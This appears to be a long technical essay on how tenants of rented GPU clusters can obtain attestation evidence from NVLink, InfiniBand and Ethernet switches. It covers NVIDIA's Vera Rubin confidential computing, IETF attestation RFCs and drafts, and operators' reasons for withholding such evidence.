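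Even if the tenant's role were perfect, the operator would still have to let the tenant's traffic reach nine management addresses while blocking everything else on that network, such as the BMCs of other racks. That would also expose the login service, and a flaw in that service could give the tenant more access than its role allows.

### Requests through the operator's software

An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the login and having its own software fetch the evidence with a nonce from the tenant. NVIDIA already offers operators this pattern for partitioning GPUs. Its Infra Controller, which assigns machines to tenants, lets a tenant create a GPU partition through a web interface without direct access to a switch. The tenant sends its request to the operator's software, which holds the credentials and passes the change to the NVLink control software, according to NVIDIA's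 *NVLink Partitioning*. A similar request could carry a nonce to a switch tray and return a signed response. The tenant operations that NVIDIA lists for NVLink include creating partitions and assigning GPUs to them, but not attestation.

Such a service would also be better than sharing the operator's own login because a leaked login might give access to far more than one rack. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* says that Infra Controller manages BMC credentials per site, not per device.

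### Partitions and the software that sets them

A tenant in a shared rack depends on the NVLink partition as well as the switches' firmware, as in a shared eight-GPU server. Control software gives the GPUs in a partition a common key and sets up routes on the GPUs and switches so that memory requests stay within the partition. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time.

According to NVIDIA's partitioning guide, Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager configure the network, and an administrator directs them through NMX-Controller. In NVIDIA's example, the controller runs on one of the switch trays, typically the first in the rack. The operator, or someone working for it, logs in there as the administrator.

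NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how the operator splits a rack between two tenants. The administrator deletes the default partition, in which all 72 GPUs can communicate, creates two empty ones, and adds GPUs one at a time until each partition has 36. Resetting the GPUs completes the change. Moving a GPU to a different partition requires little more than entering its identifier and the partition's number.

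Suppose an intruder with the administrator's password adds one of the second tenant's GPUs to the first tenant's partition. The roots of trust measure the same firmware and the TPMs hold the same start-up hashes as before, so all 54 responses still pass. None of the listed measurements covers the partition table, the routes or any other part of the running configuration.

The first tenant wouldn't learn much from its own tools either. `nvidia-smi` shows the partition number of each of the tenant's GPUs, but not which other GPUs share it. The GPU also gets that number from Fabric Manager, the software in question. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs, so the tenant might notice an interruption but be unable to find its cause. The added GPU would have a path to the tenant's GPUs, though it might still have to get past other controls, such as the one in NVIDIA's software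 for sharing memory between servers.

Every 60 seconds by default, Infra Controller compares the actual partitions with the ones tenants requested and corrects any differences. This would probably undo the intruder's change within a minute or so, unless the intruder had also reached Infra Controller. But the operator's software is checking the operator's own configuration, and the tenant sees only the reported result.

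The control software is also not measured. NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* describes NMX-Controller as a cluster application, so it starts after the operating system. The TPM registers that NVIDIA lists cover nothing later than the bootloaders and start-up settings. An altered controller could put GPUs in the wrong partition and report the right one. To cover partitions, the evidence would also need to include a measurement of the control software, with a published reference value, and a signed statement from that software of the partitions it had set.

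NMX-Controller has its own access rules, which an operator can tie to passwords or machine identities, or turn off, according to NVIDIA's *Cluster RBAC Commands*. An operator might use them to let a tenant view the partition list, but the list would be unsigned and come from software the tenant couldn't verify. Other tenants might also object to appearing in it.

### Renting the whole rack

A tenant that rents all 72 GPUs avoids much of the partition problem without needing any new evidence. A partition can't extend beyond one NVLink domain, the set of GPUs that NVLink can connect, and in an NVL72 the domain is the rack. If all 72 GPUs are in the tenant's machines, no one can add another GPU to the partition. The tenant can count the GPUs and use their attestation to check that they are 72 different devices. It still has to trust whoever administers the switches, because altered firmware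 or a bad configuration could affect its traffic even with no other tenant in the rack.

An operator would also have fewer reasons to refuse the tenant a login. The switches serve no other tenant, so a tenant who can read their configuration learns nothing about anyone else's GPUs. The operator could also hand over the administrator's account for the length of the lease and let the tenant run the control software. The operator would then have to check the trays' firmware and reset their configuration before the next lease, and the same attestation evidence would help.

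The arrangement suits large training jobs, which fill whole racks anyway. A developer that needs only eight GPUs would pay for 64 more to avoid sharing the switches. A lease can settle who uses a rack and who has its passwords, but the tenant still couldn't prove from the signed responses that they came from the trays in that rack.

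## Vera Rubin racks and NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal

The Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's 2026 rack, connects 72 GPUs through separate NVLink switches, as the GB200 rack does. NVIDIA has extended its confidential computing, including link encryption, to the whole rack. In October 2026 the company introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a developer runs its own software on an entire rented server and treats the operator as a possible attacker.

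In its public descriptions of the two products, NVIDIA promises the tenant evidence about GPUs and processors but doesn't say whether the switches supply any. The tenant could do without switch evidence if the encryption covers enough to prevent the switches from reading or altering its data.

### One protected domain of 72 GPUs

Blackwell HGX servers can encrypt NVLink traffic among at most eight GPUs. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink fabric. At a briefing covered in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA presented the NVL72 as the first trusted execution environment (hardware that shields code and data from whoever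 runs the machine) to span a rack.

The domain ends at the edge of the rack, so encrypted NVLink does not protect traffic between racks, which passes through network cards and leaf and spine switches.

### What Confidential Bare Metal changes

A bare-metal tenant rents the physical server, without the operator's hypervisor. In NVIDIA's documentation for Confidential Bare Metal, the tenant controls the host and its complete software stack. The infrastructure owner is outside the "runtime trust boundary", while the tenant's host software and administrators are inside it. The tenant no longer has to worry about a hostile hypervisor, but it has to secure an entire operating system.

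The limit to "runtime" is important because the operator has the machine before the lease starts and keeps physical control of it throughout. In the cloud company Lambda's ordinary bare-metal service, for example, customers get direct access to the processor, memory, GPUs and TPM, and can use the TPM to attest the server. Lambda runs the baseboard management controller, which controls the order in which the server boots. A tenant can get start-up evidence from the server without asking Lambda, but has no comparable access to the switches.

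### Which clouds offer it

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). At the same time, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers. Cohere, which develops language models, plans to use the bare-metal option in its Model Vault service.

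Google Cloud has the most specific plan. It will be among the first to offer confidential computing across a rack on bare-metal machines, according to the Russian trade report *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (ServerNews, 2026). The report's example is A4X Max, which uses GB300 NVL72 racks. AI labs already rent that hardware as virtual machines. NVIDIA says Thinking Machines Lab uses it to speed up training and OpenAI uses it for inference.

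Jiemian also names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. It doesn't specify which form each one supports, so they may offer confidential virtual machines or containers instead of bare metal.

Cloud providers are separately deploying Vera Rubin racks. In August, NVIDIA listed five clouds running them, and *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on October 1 that CoreWeave's customers could use them.

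| Cloud | Confidential computing from NVIDIA | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Bare metal planned on A4X Max (GB300 racks) | Running; rental in Europe announced for November 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Supported, form not specified | Available to customers |
| Microsoft Azure | Supported, form not specified | Running |
| Nebius | Supported, form not specified | Running |
| Nscale | Supported, form not specified | Not on NVIDIA's August list |
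| Oracle | Not in Jiemian's report | Running |

None of these announcements names a particular cloud that offers Confidential Bare Metal on a Vera Rubin NVL72. A developer that wants both should confirm with the cloud provider that they are available together before signing a lease.

### Who collects the evidence, and from what

With Confidential Bare Metal, NVIDIA expects AI labs to verify the environment themselves, so the tenant collects the evidence, at least from the servers it controls. This improves on the GB200 switch trays, where the operator holds the login.

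It is less clear which components the evidence covers. NVIDIA's product page describes attestation as a check on "compute assets", which would naturally mean GPUs and processors. NVIDIA's overview of its attestation services is also about GPUs, although it links to the tools for Protected PCIe, the Hopper mode in which a tenant can attest switches. Neither page establishes whether a Vera Rubin tenant receives evidence from the NVLink switches.

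There is one sign that NVIDIA wants attestation to cover the switches. In June 2026, two of its engineers gave a talk on attestation for Vera Rubin (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). Their abstract mentions the challenge of attesting "dozens of GPUs, CPUs, and NVSwitches as a unified trusted system", but doesn't specify who would receive the switches' evidence. The talk also covered out-of-band attestation, which collects evidence over a path separate from the tenant's software. If the switch evidence takes that path, it will probably reach the operator first.

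NVIDIA says attestation on Blackwell servers typically happens once, at start-up, before the owner releases its decryption keys. That may be enough for a short inference session, but a training run can last for weeks, and the operator may replace a failed part during that time. A training tenant should therefore repeat the check after every repair.

### The NVLink 6 switch chip

The switches in a Vera Rubin rack use a new chip, the NVLink 6 switch. NVIDIA lists it among the devices that support SPDM attestation, along with network cards such as the ConnectX-9.

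On a GB200 tray, the root of trust that signs the evidence is separate from the switch chip, and only the layout of the circuit board connects the two. Someone who could rework the board might make the switch load different firmware while the root of trust continued to measure the clean version.

A root of trust inside the switch chip would make that much harder, because the same chip would sign the evidence and carry the data. NVIDIA lists the NVLink 6 chip itself as an attesting device, which suggests this design. But the document allows for both internal and external roots of trust, and its introduction doesn't specify which kind this chip has.

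A tenant could get much of what it needs for an independent check from NVIDIA, which publishes reference values and runs a public web service that provides the certificates used in attestation. The tenant could therefore get a certificate chain even if the operator's login rules kept it from reading one on the switch.

Better evidence from the chip helps a tenant only if the tenant's request for it can reach the chip. NVIDIA defines attestation as a process in which a host or platform checks a device. For a network card in a bare-metal server, the host is the tenant's own machine. An NVLink switch is in a separate tray, where the nearest host is the tray's control processor, which normally belongs to the operator.

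### Joining separate components into one system

If the tenant got evidence from everything in the rack, its verifier would receive reports from 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the switches. Even if every report passed verification, the tenant still couldn't tell whether the components were in the same rack or carried its data.

Nertney and Gilson say one challenge NVIDIA has run into is binding separate components into trusted subsystems, to prevent relay and substitution attacks. They treat it as one of the open problems that the industry has to solve together, even though NVIDIA makes the GPUs, the processors and the switches itself. This is consistent with the GB200 evidence, which contains nothing to identify the rack.

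There are several ways to bind components, each with a drawback:

- The manufacturer could sign a list of the serial numbers in each rack. A tenant would find this easy to check, but every repair would make the list out of date, and someone would have to sign a new one. If that were the operator, the tenant would be back to trusting it.
- Each component could report the identities of the components at the other end of its links, as the NVSwitches in Hopper servers can. These reports stay current after repairs. However, the tenant has to collect them from every component and make sure that they agree.
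- Two components could set up a shared key over the link between them and sign a record of the exchange. Only the device that holds the key can then read the traffic, so evidence from a spare device elsewhere would be no use to an attacker.

Encrypted NVLink already requires the GPUs to have keys for one another. If each GPU's evidence includes its part in setting up those keys, the tenant can bind the 72 GPUs together without identifying any switch. NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how the GPUs in a rack agree on keys. If software on a switch tray distributed the keys, the operator could obtain them too, and the encryption would protect very little from the operator.

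Checking evidence is already hard for customers with simpler systems. VentureBeat cites research by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the market research firm IDC in which 84 percent of respondents had difficulty validating attestation.

### BlueField Astra and the tenant's view of the network

Giving a tenant the whole server creates a security risk for other tenants. Suppose an operator separates customers with network labels, 10 for one developer and 20 for another. If software on the server sets the label, the first developer controls that software and could change its label to 20, which might let it join the second developer's network.

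NVIDIA's answer is BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA introduced in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72. Each compute tray contains a BlueField-4, a processor that runs the operator's network software separately from the tenant's. The tray also has ConnectX-9 network cards, which carry GPU traffic to other racks. Astra links the two directly:

1. The operator sends its network rules to the BlueField-4 through a management port that the tenant can't use.
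2. Software on the BlueField-4 programs the ConnectX-9 cards over dedicated connections, without involving the server's main processor.
3. The cards enforce the rules in hardware.
4. The tenant's software sends and receives data through the cards, but can't manage them.

In the example, the first developer could no longer change its label, even with full control of the server. An intruder who broke into its machines couldn't either, so the arrangement benefits every tenant in the building.

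NVIDIA blocks tenants from making changes and says they also can't "gain visibility into network provisioning", so they can't see which rules apply to their own cards. If the operator mistakenly gave both developers label 10, neither could find the error by reading the configuration. NVIDIA says Astra gives cloud providers clearer audit trails, but doesn't mention giving tenants access to them.

So Astra's way of protecting tenants from one another does limit some of what each can verify. The protection requires only that tenants can't change the rules. An operator might not want to reveal its whole network layout, but it could let the BlueField-4 sign a statement of the rules for one tenant's cards and give that tenant a copy. NVIDIA doesn't describe such a feature.

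A signed statement would be only as trustworthy as the software that produced it, and that software is harder to verify than switch firmware. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its own firmware, but cloud companies run their own software on the BlueField-4. Those companies would have to publish hashes of their software and give outsiders some reason to trust the code. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's list of attesting devices includes the ConnectX-9, but the only BlueField processor on it is the older BlueField-3. Evidence from a ConnectX-9 could show that the card runs genuine firmware, but that firmware will enforce whatever rules the BlueField-4 gives it. It is also unclear whether Astra lets the tenant's server request that evidence at all, or treats the request as a management function.

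A tenant can limit the damage by encrypting its data before it reaches the card. Encrypting it on the card would be a weaker choice if the operator's processor also controlled the card's keys.

### The case for encryption instead of switch evidence

VentureBeat claims that Vera Rubin customers can verify their systems cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud providers. Applied to NVLink switches, the argument would be that the tenant attests all 72 GPUs, and each GPU encrypts the data it sends and checks the data it receives. A switch with altered firmware would handle only ciphertext, and the receiving GPU would reject anything the switch changed. The tenant therefore wouldn't need to know what firmware the switch runs, just as someone who uses a secure website doesn't need to inspect the routers along the way.

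This argument works well for ordinary messages between GPUs. The tenant also no longer needs a login to the trays, reference values for their firmware or proof of which rack they are in. The argument covers a bad partition too, because a GPU wrongly added to the tenant's group wouldn't have the keys. All this assumes that the switches and the operator's software can't obtain the GPUs' keys.

Encryption does leave some things exposed. One is the pattern of traffic. A switch has to know where each packet is going, and can count packets and time them. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for every GPU in the rack to hold a full copy. After each training step, the GPUs add up their gradients, which at two bytes per parameter come to 16 GB. In the common ring method, each of N GPUs sends 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N times that amount:

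- Sent by each GPU: 2 × 71 ÷ 72 × 16 GB ≈ 31.6 GB per step
- An observer's estimate of the model's size: 31.6 GB ÷ 1.97 ÷ 2 bytes ≈ 8 billion parameters

The observer has to guess the method and the number format, and large jobs split their models in ways that complicate the calculation. Even so, someone watching the switches could learn roughly how big a model is, how long each step takes and when training pauses. Padding the traffic would hide some of this but slow training.

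Attestation evidence from the switches wouldn't fix the leak, though. Operators need traffic counters to find faults, so a switch running genuine firmware can also count a tenant's bytes. Attestation might rule out firmware with extra surveillance features, but not ordinary monitoring.

Similarly, encryption doesn't protect availability, because a subverted switch can still drop or delay packets. The tenant could use switch evidence to find out whether altered firmware caused the problem, but not to prevent it, and an operator that wants to stop a job can turn off the power. Service guarantees and a second provider are more useful for availability than signed firmware hashes.

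### Sums that a switch has to read

The argument from encryption is weakest when the switch does arithmetic on the data. A feature called NVLink SHARP lets NVLink switches add up gradients as they pass through. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 NVL72, the rack used in Google's A4X Max, list support for it. In the example, the feature would nearly halve the traffic each GPU sends, from 31.6 GB to roughly 16 GB.

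A switch can't add numbers it can't read. Fast encryption typically combines each number with a secret mask, bit by bit. Suppose one GPU encrypts 3 with a mask of 6, which gives 5, and another encrypts 5 with a mask of 3, which gives 6. The switch adds 5 and 6 to get 11. Removing both masks from 11 gives 14 instead of the correct sum, 8. Addition also invalidates the codes that let a GPU detect altered data.

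A designer could deal with this in three ways:

| Design | Cost | Does the tenant need switch evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The GPUs do the adding, and switches only carry ciphertext | Nearly twice the traffic for these sums | Not to protect the data |
| The switches hold keys, decrypt the numbers, add them and encrypt the total | Every switch that adds can read gradients and falsify totals | Yes |
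| The GPUs use a kind of encryption that allows addition | Extra computation, and a poor fit for the rounded numbers used in training | Not for secrecy, but possibly for correct totals |

The last design is simple with whole numbers. Each GPU adds a secret number to its value, and the receiver subtracts the total of the secret numbers. But gradients are usually floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits, so adding a secret number large enough to hide a small gradient would also wipe out most of the gradient's digits.

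NVIDIA's description of the Vera Rubin security domain doesn't specify which design the rack uses, or whether NVLink SHARP works in confidential mode. These details determine whether the tenant has to trust the switches. If the switches hold keys, they belong to the trusted computing base (everything that must behave correctly for the tenant's secrets to stay safe), and a tenant without evidence from them hasn't checked everything it has to trust.

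A tenant could get some evidence of whether the switches can read its gradients by timing the same large gradient sum with confidential mode on and off. If the sum takes nearly twice as long with the mode on, the GPUs are probably doing the adding. If the time hardly changes and the sum still runs in the switches, the switches can probably read the gradients. Other overheads could affect the timing, so the tenant should also ask NVIDIA. The tenant could keep its gradients out of the switches' arithmetic by turning off in-switch summing in its own software, but switches that already had the keys could still decrypt whatever passed through.

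## Leaf and spine switches in commercial clouds

Training data that leaves a rack passes through leaf and spine switches, which a tenant normally shares with other customers. In the example cluster, the tenant's 32 GPUs share eight leaf switches with up to 224 other GPUs, and the 16 spine switches with the whole cluster. Because other customers use these switches, the operator can't hand them over to one tenant for the length of a lease, as it could with the switches in a Hopper server or a fully rented GB200 rack.

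In December 2024 the IETF published RFC 9683, which describes the procedure for attesting switches like these, and RFC 9684, which defines the commands. Both help an operator check its own equipment. A tenant could check the same signed evidence but would need the operator's permission to collect it, and neither document explains how to pass a result on to a customer.

### A procedure for network administrators

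RFC 9683, by Fedorkow and colleagues, centers on an operator that wants to check particular devices in its own network. The verifier can be the operator's management station, and the relying party is ultimately a network administrator. The RFC does not cover the exchange between the verifier and the relying party.

An administrator would hardly notice the omission, because the verifier's conclusion appears on their own screen. A tenant belongs to another company and needs a message showing which switches passed, under which rules, when, and in response to whose nonce. The operator and the tenant would have to agree on the message's format themselves.

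*A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024) defines the commands. YANG is a language for describing what management software can read and change on a network device. One command takes a nonce and returns a TPM quote. Another returns the event log, which lists the individual hashes behind the quote. Because the responses can reveal which software a switch runs, the document recommends letting only authorized verifiers use these commands.

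That rule doesn't exclude tenants. The recommended access controls can limit each user to chosen commands, so an operator could let a tenant's verifier request quotes without letting it configure anything. But the tenant would still need a connection to the switch, normally over the management network.

### Relay attacks and serial numbers

RFC 9683 includes a defense against relay attacks. A switch's TPM holds one key that identifies the switch and typically another that signs quotes, and the manufacturer certifies both with the same serial number. Suppose an administrator wants to check the switch with serial number 17:

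1. The verifier opens an encrypted connection, and the switch uses its identity key to prove that it is number 17.
2. The verifier sends a nonce and gets back a quote.
3. The verifier checks that the certificate for the key that signed the quote also has the number 17.

If an intruder had altered switch 17 and made it pass along a quote from switch 18, the two serial numbers would differ and the check would fail.

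This works only if the verifier already knows the switch should be number 17. An operator can look that up in its purchase and installation records, but a tenant has only the network address that the operator gave it. If the operator pointed that address at switch 90 in a storeroom, both certificates would have the number 90, and the tenant would have no reason to object.

Fedorkow and colleagues also advise the owner to protect its switches physically, because a thief could move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit switch, whose evidence might then look authentic. In a rented cluster, the operator owns the switches, so a tenant that checks every signature itself still depends on the operator's physical security.

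RFC 9683 also outlines a mode in which two routers challenge each other directly, and suggests carrying the evidence over existing link protocols, but it leaves the details to others. In principle, a tenant's server could challenge the leaf switch at the other end of its cable in the same way, without touching the management network. The tenant in the example could reach its eight leaf switches like this, but not the 16 spine switches behind them. An altered leaf switch could also pass the check by forwarding the challenge to an unaltered one, unless the evidence included something that only the device on that cable could have, such as the link's encryption key.

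### What NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches measure

NVIDIA's newer InfiniBand switches run a version of NVOS, the operating system of the GB200 switch trays. NVIDIA's *Overview* of the InfiniBand manual gives its intended readers as network administrators. According to NVIDIA's *TPM*, the switch records its start-up in three registers:

| Register | What it records | What a verifier can learn from it |
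|---|---|---|
| 0 | The UEFI firmware | Whether the control processor started from genuine firmware |
| 4 | Two bootloaders (Shim and GRUB) and the Linux kernel | Whether the core of the operating system is genuine |
| 7 | The certificates that secure boot uses | Whose software the switch agrees to start |

None of the three covers the firmware of the chip that forwards packets. On a GB200 tray, separate SPDM responses cover the switch chips, and NVIDIA's manual for NVLink switches has attestation sections on both SPDM and the TPM. The attestation chapter of the InfiniBand manual, which NVIDIA last updated in June 2026, has a section only on the TPM. A clean TPM quote from an InfiniBand switch would therefore show that the control processor had started genuine software, but would give no direct evidence about the forwarding chip.

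According to NVIDIA, an administrator collects the quote in the same way as on a GB200 tray and can also upload the event log. The log is particularly useful for register 4, which holds one combined hash, so an update to any of the three programs changes the whole value. A verifier with the log can see the separate hashes and recompute the combined one to confirm that nobody has edited the log. It might find that only the kernel has changed since last month, but it still needs the correct hash for the new kernel. NVIDIA lists no reference value for register 4 on GB200 trays, so a tenant should ask whether one exists for InfiniBand.

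The tenant should also check which certificate it receives. NVOS lets an administrator import an owner's certificate for attestation alongside the manufacturer's. Owners have good reasons to do this, such as labeling equipment from several manufacturers consistently. But an operator could issue its own certificate for any key, including one held in software outside a TPM. A tenant that doesn't want to rely on the operator therefore needs the manufacturer's certificate.

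The quotes don't cover InfiniBand partition keys, just as the evidence from a GB200 tray doesn't cover NVLink partitions. The start-up measurements end with the kernel, and the subnet manager, which assigns the keys, starts later or runs on another machine.

Switches in older clusters may provide less attestation evidence. The manual's companion hardware guide covers the 800-gigabit Quantum-3 generation, and an appendix helps administrators move from MLNX-OS, an earlier operating system. A tenant renting older equipment should check which operating system its switches run before asking for NVOS attestation quotes.

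### Arista and Cisco Ethernet switches

Two services, Enrollz and Attestz, check Arista's Ethernet switches. According to Mahabaleshwar (2026), Enrollz verifies the identity in the switch's TPM and replaces the owner's certificates, while Attestz examines the boot measurements for signs of tampering. In a cloud, the owner is the operator.

Cisco's *Nexus Hyperfabric Security White Paper* describes a service in which Cisco verifies switches from outside the company that operates them. The switches connect out to Cisco's cloud, which manages them. The cloud checks each switch's identity certificate and a fingerprint of its software, and the switch checks that it has reached the real service. If either side rejects the other, they don't connect. A switch also stops booting if it detects modified software.

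A tenant may prefer a verifier that the operator doesn't control, but Cisco's verifier also configures the switches and sends them their software, so Cisco would largely be checking its own work. The results go to the operator because the operator is Cisco's customer.

The operator could give a tenant a read-only account, but Cisco assigns the read-only role for a whole organization, meaning everything one Cisco customer runs. The account would probably also reveal other tenants' network settings. A signed result covering only that tenant's switches would be safer.

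### Audit reports and questions for cloud providers

Cloud providers commonly use audit reports to assure customers about equipment the customers can't inspect. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor might confirm that the company has a process for updating switches and that staff followed it in a sample of cases.

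A tenant would benefit from both audits and attestation quotes. An audit of January to June doesn't show which firmware a particular leaf switch booted in July, but an auditor can check things that a quote doesn't cover, such as who has the administrators' passwords, who approves configuration changes and who can enter the building.

The two could also work together. Fedorkow and colleagues say attestation should reassure auditors as well as administrators. An auditor with access to the management network could check the quotes of all 48 switches in the example cluster instead of a sample, and give customers the conclusion without the firmware details.

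A developer comparing AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave could put the same questions to each:

- Do the switches between racks produce signed evidence, and how often does someone check it?
- Can a customer get the evidence itself, or a signed result?
- Can the customer choose the nonce?
- Who runs the verifier, and where do its root certificates and reference values come from?
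- How does the provider decide which switches to include in a customer's result?

The source of the certificates matters most when a cloud company designs its own switches, because the manufacturer's root certificate then comes from the operator and gives the tenant no independent assurance. Such a company could let an outside firm inspect the switch software and publish the expected hashes, and have that firm or another vouch for the switches' keys.

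### Why an operator might refuse

An operator has several reasons to keep switch evidence to itself, and some are better than others.

The most obvious risk of giving tenants a switch's attestation evidence is that it reveals firmware versions, a concern RFC 9683 also raises. An attacker who doesn't know the version could still try an exploit, but a failed attempt might set off an alarm.

A verifier can avoid most of this exposure by returning only a signed pass or fail. The operator and the tenant should agree on the rules beforehand, because a tenant who could set a new minimum version with every request could work out the version by asking repeatedly. With 16 possible releases, four well-chosen requests would be enough. A fail is also sensitive, because a hostile tenant may learn from it that a switch still needs a repair. The parties could agree that the operator learns of a failure first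 and has a short, fixed time to fix it, but an honest tenant's data may be passing through the switch in the meantime.

Evidence also reveals device identities and layout. RFC 9683 requires serial numbers in the certificates and assumes that network equipment doesn't need to hide its identity. This is reasonable when administrators are checking their own switches. But if two tenants received the same serial number, they could work out that they share a switch, which would help an attacker trying to get close to a particular victim. The RFC also says that network equipment generally follows a rule against leaking the identity of a router's neighbors to unauthorized parties.

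In a commercial cloud, a verifier could replace each switch's serial number with a code that stays the same for one tenant but differs between tenants. The tenant could still tell whether June's attestation result covered the same switches as May's. But it would have to trust the verifier to assign the codes honestly, and it couldn't compare them with a manufacturer's list of serial numbers.

A third objection is that evidence from a shared switch could reveal information about other tenants. This objection is fairly weak for start-up evidence, because the hashes describe the switch's software and, according to RFC 9683, attestation information is unlikely to contain private details about the network's users. It is much stronger if a tenant asks for the switch's configuration, because forwarding rules and partition keys can show who else is in the cluster and how many servers they have. An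 operator could reasonably share the hashes and refuse the full configuration.

Many tenants asking at once could also burden the switches. If 32 tenants each rented 32 GPUs in the example cluster and each checked its own 24 switches, one round would take:

- Separate checks: 32 tenants × 24 switches = 768 quotes
- One shared verifier: 48 quotes

RFC 9684 warns that requests for large logs could consume enough of a switch's resources to interrupt its service. A shared verifier avoids repeating the requests for each tenant. It could include every tenant's nonce by hashing all 32 together and using the result as the nonce for each switch. Each tenant would then receive the list of nonces, find its own and recompute the hash.

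Finally, an operator may refuse because tenant access would open a route into the management network. That is a strong reason not to give a tenant a login, but not a good reason to withhold evidence, because the operator's own software can send out a signed quote. NVOS can already send the quote to an outside server, and Cisco's switches open their own connections to Cisco's cloud. Only the nonce has to enter the network, and the operator's software can check its length and format before passing it on.

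### Who could run an independent verifier

Signed results address most of the operator's concerns, but they help the tenant only if someone other than the operator decides what passes. The manufacturer could do this, as in Cisco's service. It already knows the correct firmware hashes and which serial numbers it sold to whom. But it would be judging its own products, and it might be slow to fail a switch over a flaw it hadn't yet announced. An auditor or a specialist company would have a smaller conflict of interest, but would need access to the evidence and accurate reference values from every manufacturer whose switches are in the cluster.

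The verifier could also run in the operator's building, inside a confidential virtual machine. The tenant would first attest that machine to confirm that it runs the agreed program, and then rely on the results it signs. The raw evidence would never leave the management network, and the operator couldn't alter the program's decisions. The tenant would want to read the source code to look for weak checks, and the operator would want to read it to look for leaks.

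The operator still tells the verifier which 24 switches carry the tenant's traffic, and could list a clean switch in place of an altered one. The verifier can insist on 24 different serial numbers, and the manufacturer might confirm that it delivered all 24 switches to that data center, but neither check would expose the substitution. Some IETF proposals approach this problem by letting a customer ask about a network path instead of named devices.

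### Guidance on protecting model weights

Developers worried about model theft have another source of requirements. RAND, a research organization, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report on securing model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says the highest, Security Level 5, could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Such institutions would be well able to attack a switch.

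SecurityWeek, reporting on RAND's 2024 proposals, said the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. Its two examples were hardware that decrypts weights for use without letting them leave in readable form, and completely isolated networks.

Both would change what a tenant needs from its switches. If weights leave the secure hardware only when encrypted, a subverted switch can't read them, for the same reason that encrypted NVLink protects ordinary messages between GPUs. Gradients would need to be encrypted too. RAND (2026) has since extended its framework to secrets other than the weights, so protecting only the weights looks too narrow.

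An isolated network would remove the other tenants and cut off many intruders, but it would be hard to build with leaf and spine switches that many customers share. Isolation also can't fix a switch that arrived with altered firmware, so start-up evidence would still be useful when the equipment was installed and after each repair. The operator of a dedicated network would have less reason to withhold this evidence, since it would have no other customers to protect.

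The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on requirements that take years to plan, including building facilities and buying hardware. Giving tenants evidence from switches also requires early planning, because the operator has to choose switches whose root of trust covers the forwarding chip, record their serial numbers as they arrive, and provide a way for signed evidence to leave the management network. A developer that waits until it signs the lease can ask for better reports from the installed switches, but it can't add a measurement that their hardware doesn't make.

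## IETF proposals for customers to request evidence about a network path

RFC 9683 describes how an operator can check its own switches. Two other IETF proposals are for customers who want assurance about the operator's equipment. In Network Attestation for Secure Routing (NASR), the customer asks for a path with certain properties and receives a verifier's conclusion about the devices on it. In Trusted Path Routing, the operator keeps the customer's sensitive traffic on devices that have recently passed a check.

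Both proposals exist only as Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed. The IETF adopted neither, and the main draft of each has expired. They are still relevant to tenants because a rented cluster with one operator and known customers is an easier setting than the telecommunications networks the proposals mostly address.

### From path request to attestation result

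Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (NASR) Architecture*, add one role to those in RFC 9334. The orchestrator is software, run by the operator, that chooses the devices and arranges the collection of their evidence. With one customer and one operator, a request goes like this:

1. The customer sends a path request, which lists the properties the path must have.
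2. The orchestrator chooses devices that qualify and sends an empty evidence record along the path.
3. Each device adds its own evidence, or an attestation result it already has, and passes the record on.
4. The verifier checks the completed record and issues a path attestation result.
5. The orchestrator forwards the result to the customer.

A tenant in the example cluster could ask for a path on which every switch has secure boot enabled and runs firmware no older than a certain version. The tenant would receive only the verifier's conclusion and would not be able to log in to the switches or see their firmware hashes.

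In an alternative version, the orchestrator collects evidence from each device over a management protocol and gives it to the verifier, which sends the result directly to the customer. Most operators would probably find this easier, since RFC 9684 already defines commands for requesting a quote from a switch, while passing a record from switch to switch would require new software on every switch. But because that record would travel over the links between the switches, it could reveal something about how they are connected. The customer can also start the record on its own device, so a tenant could send one from its server.

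If a path crosses several operators' networks, the first operator passes the request to the others. A developer training a model across two companies' data centers could then ask one company for a result covering both.

### What a dishonest orchestrator could do

In this design, the switch manufacturers supply the verifiers and the reference values, so a path with switches from several manufacturers may need several verifiers. A verifier can run inside or outside the operator's network. A tenant should prefer one that runs outside, or one in a confidential virtual machine that the tenant can attest.

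Even an honest verifier sees only what the orchestrator arranges for it to see. A dishonest orchestrator could try several things:

| Action by the orchestrator | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Altering a switch's evidence | The switch's signature |
| Sending last month's result again | A nonce from the tenant, included in the result |
| Asking the verifier for a weaker check than the tenant requested | A result that repeats the tenant's request |
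| Leaving out a switch that failed and trying again | A verifier that reports every failure directly to the tenant |
| Collecting evidence from clean switches and sending the traffic through others | Evidence tied to the traffic itself |

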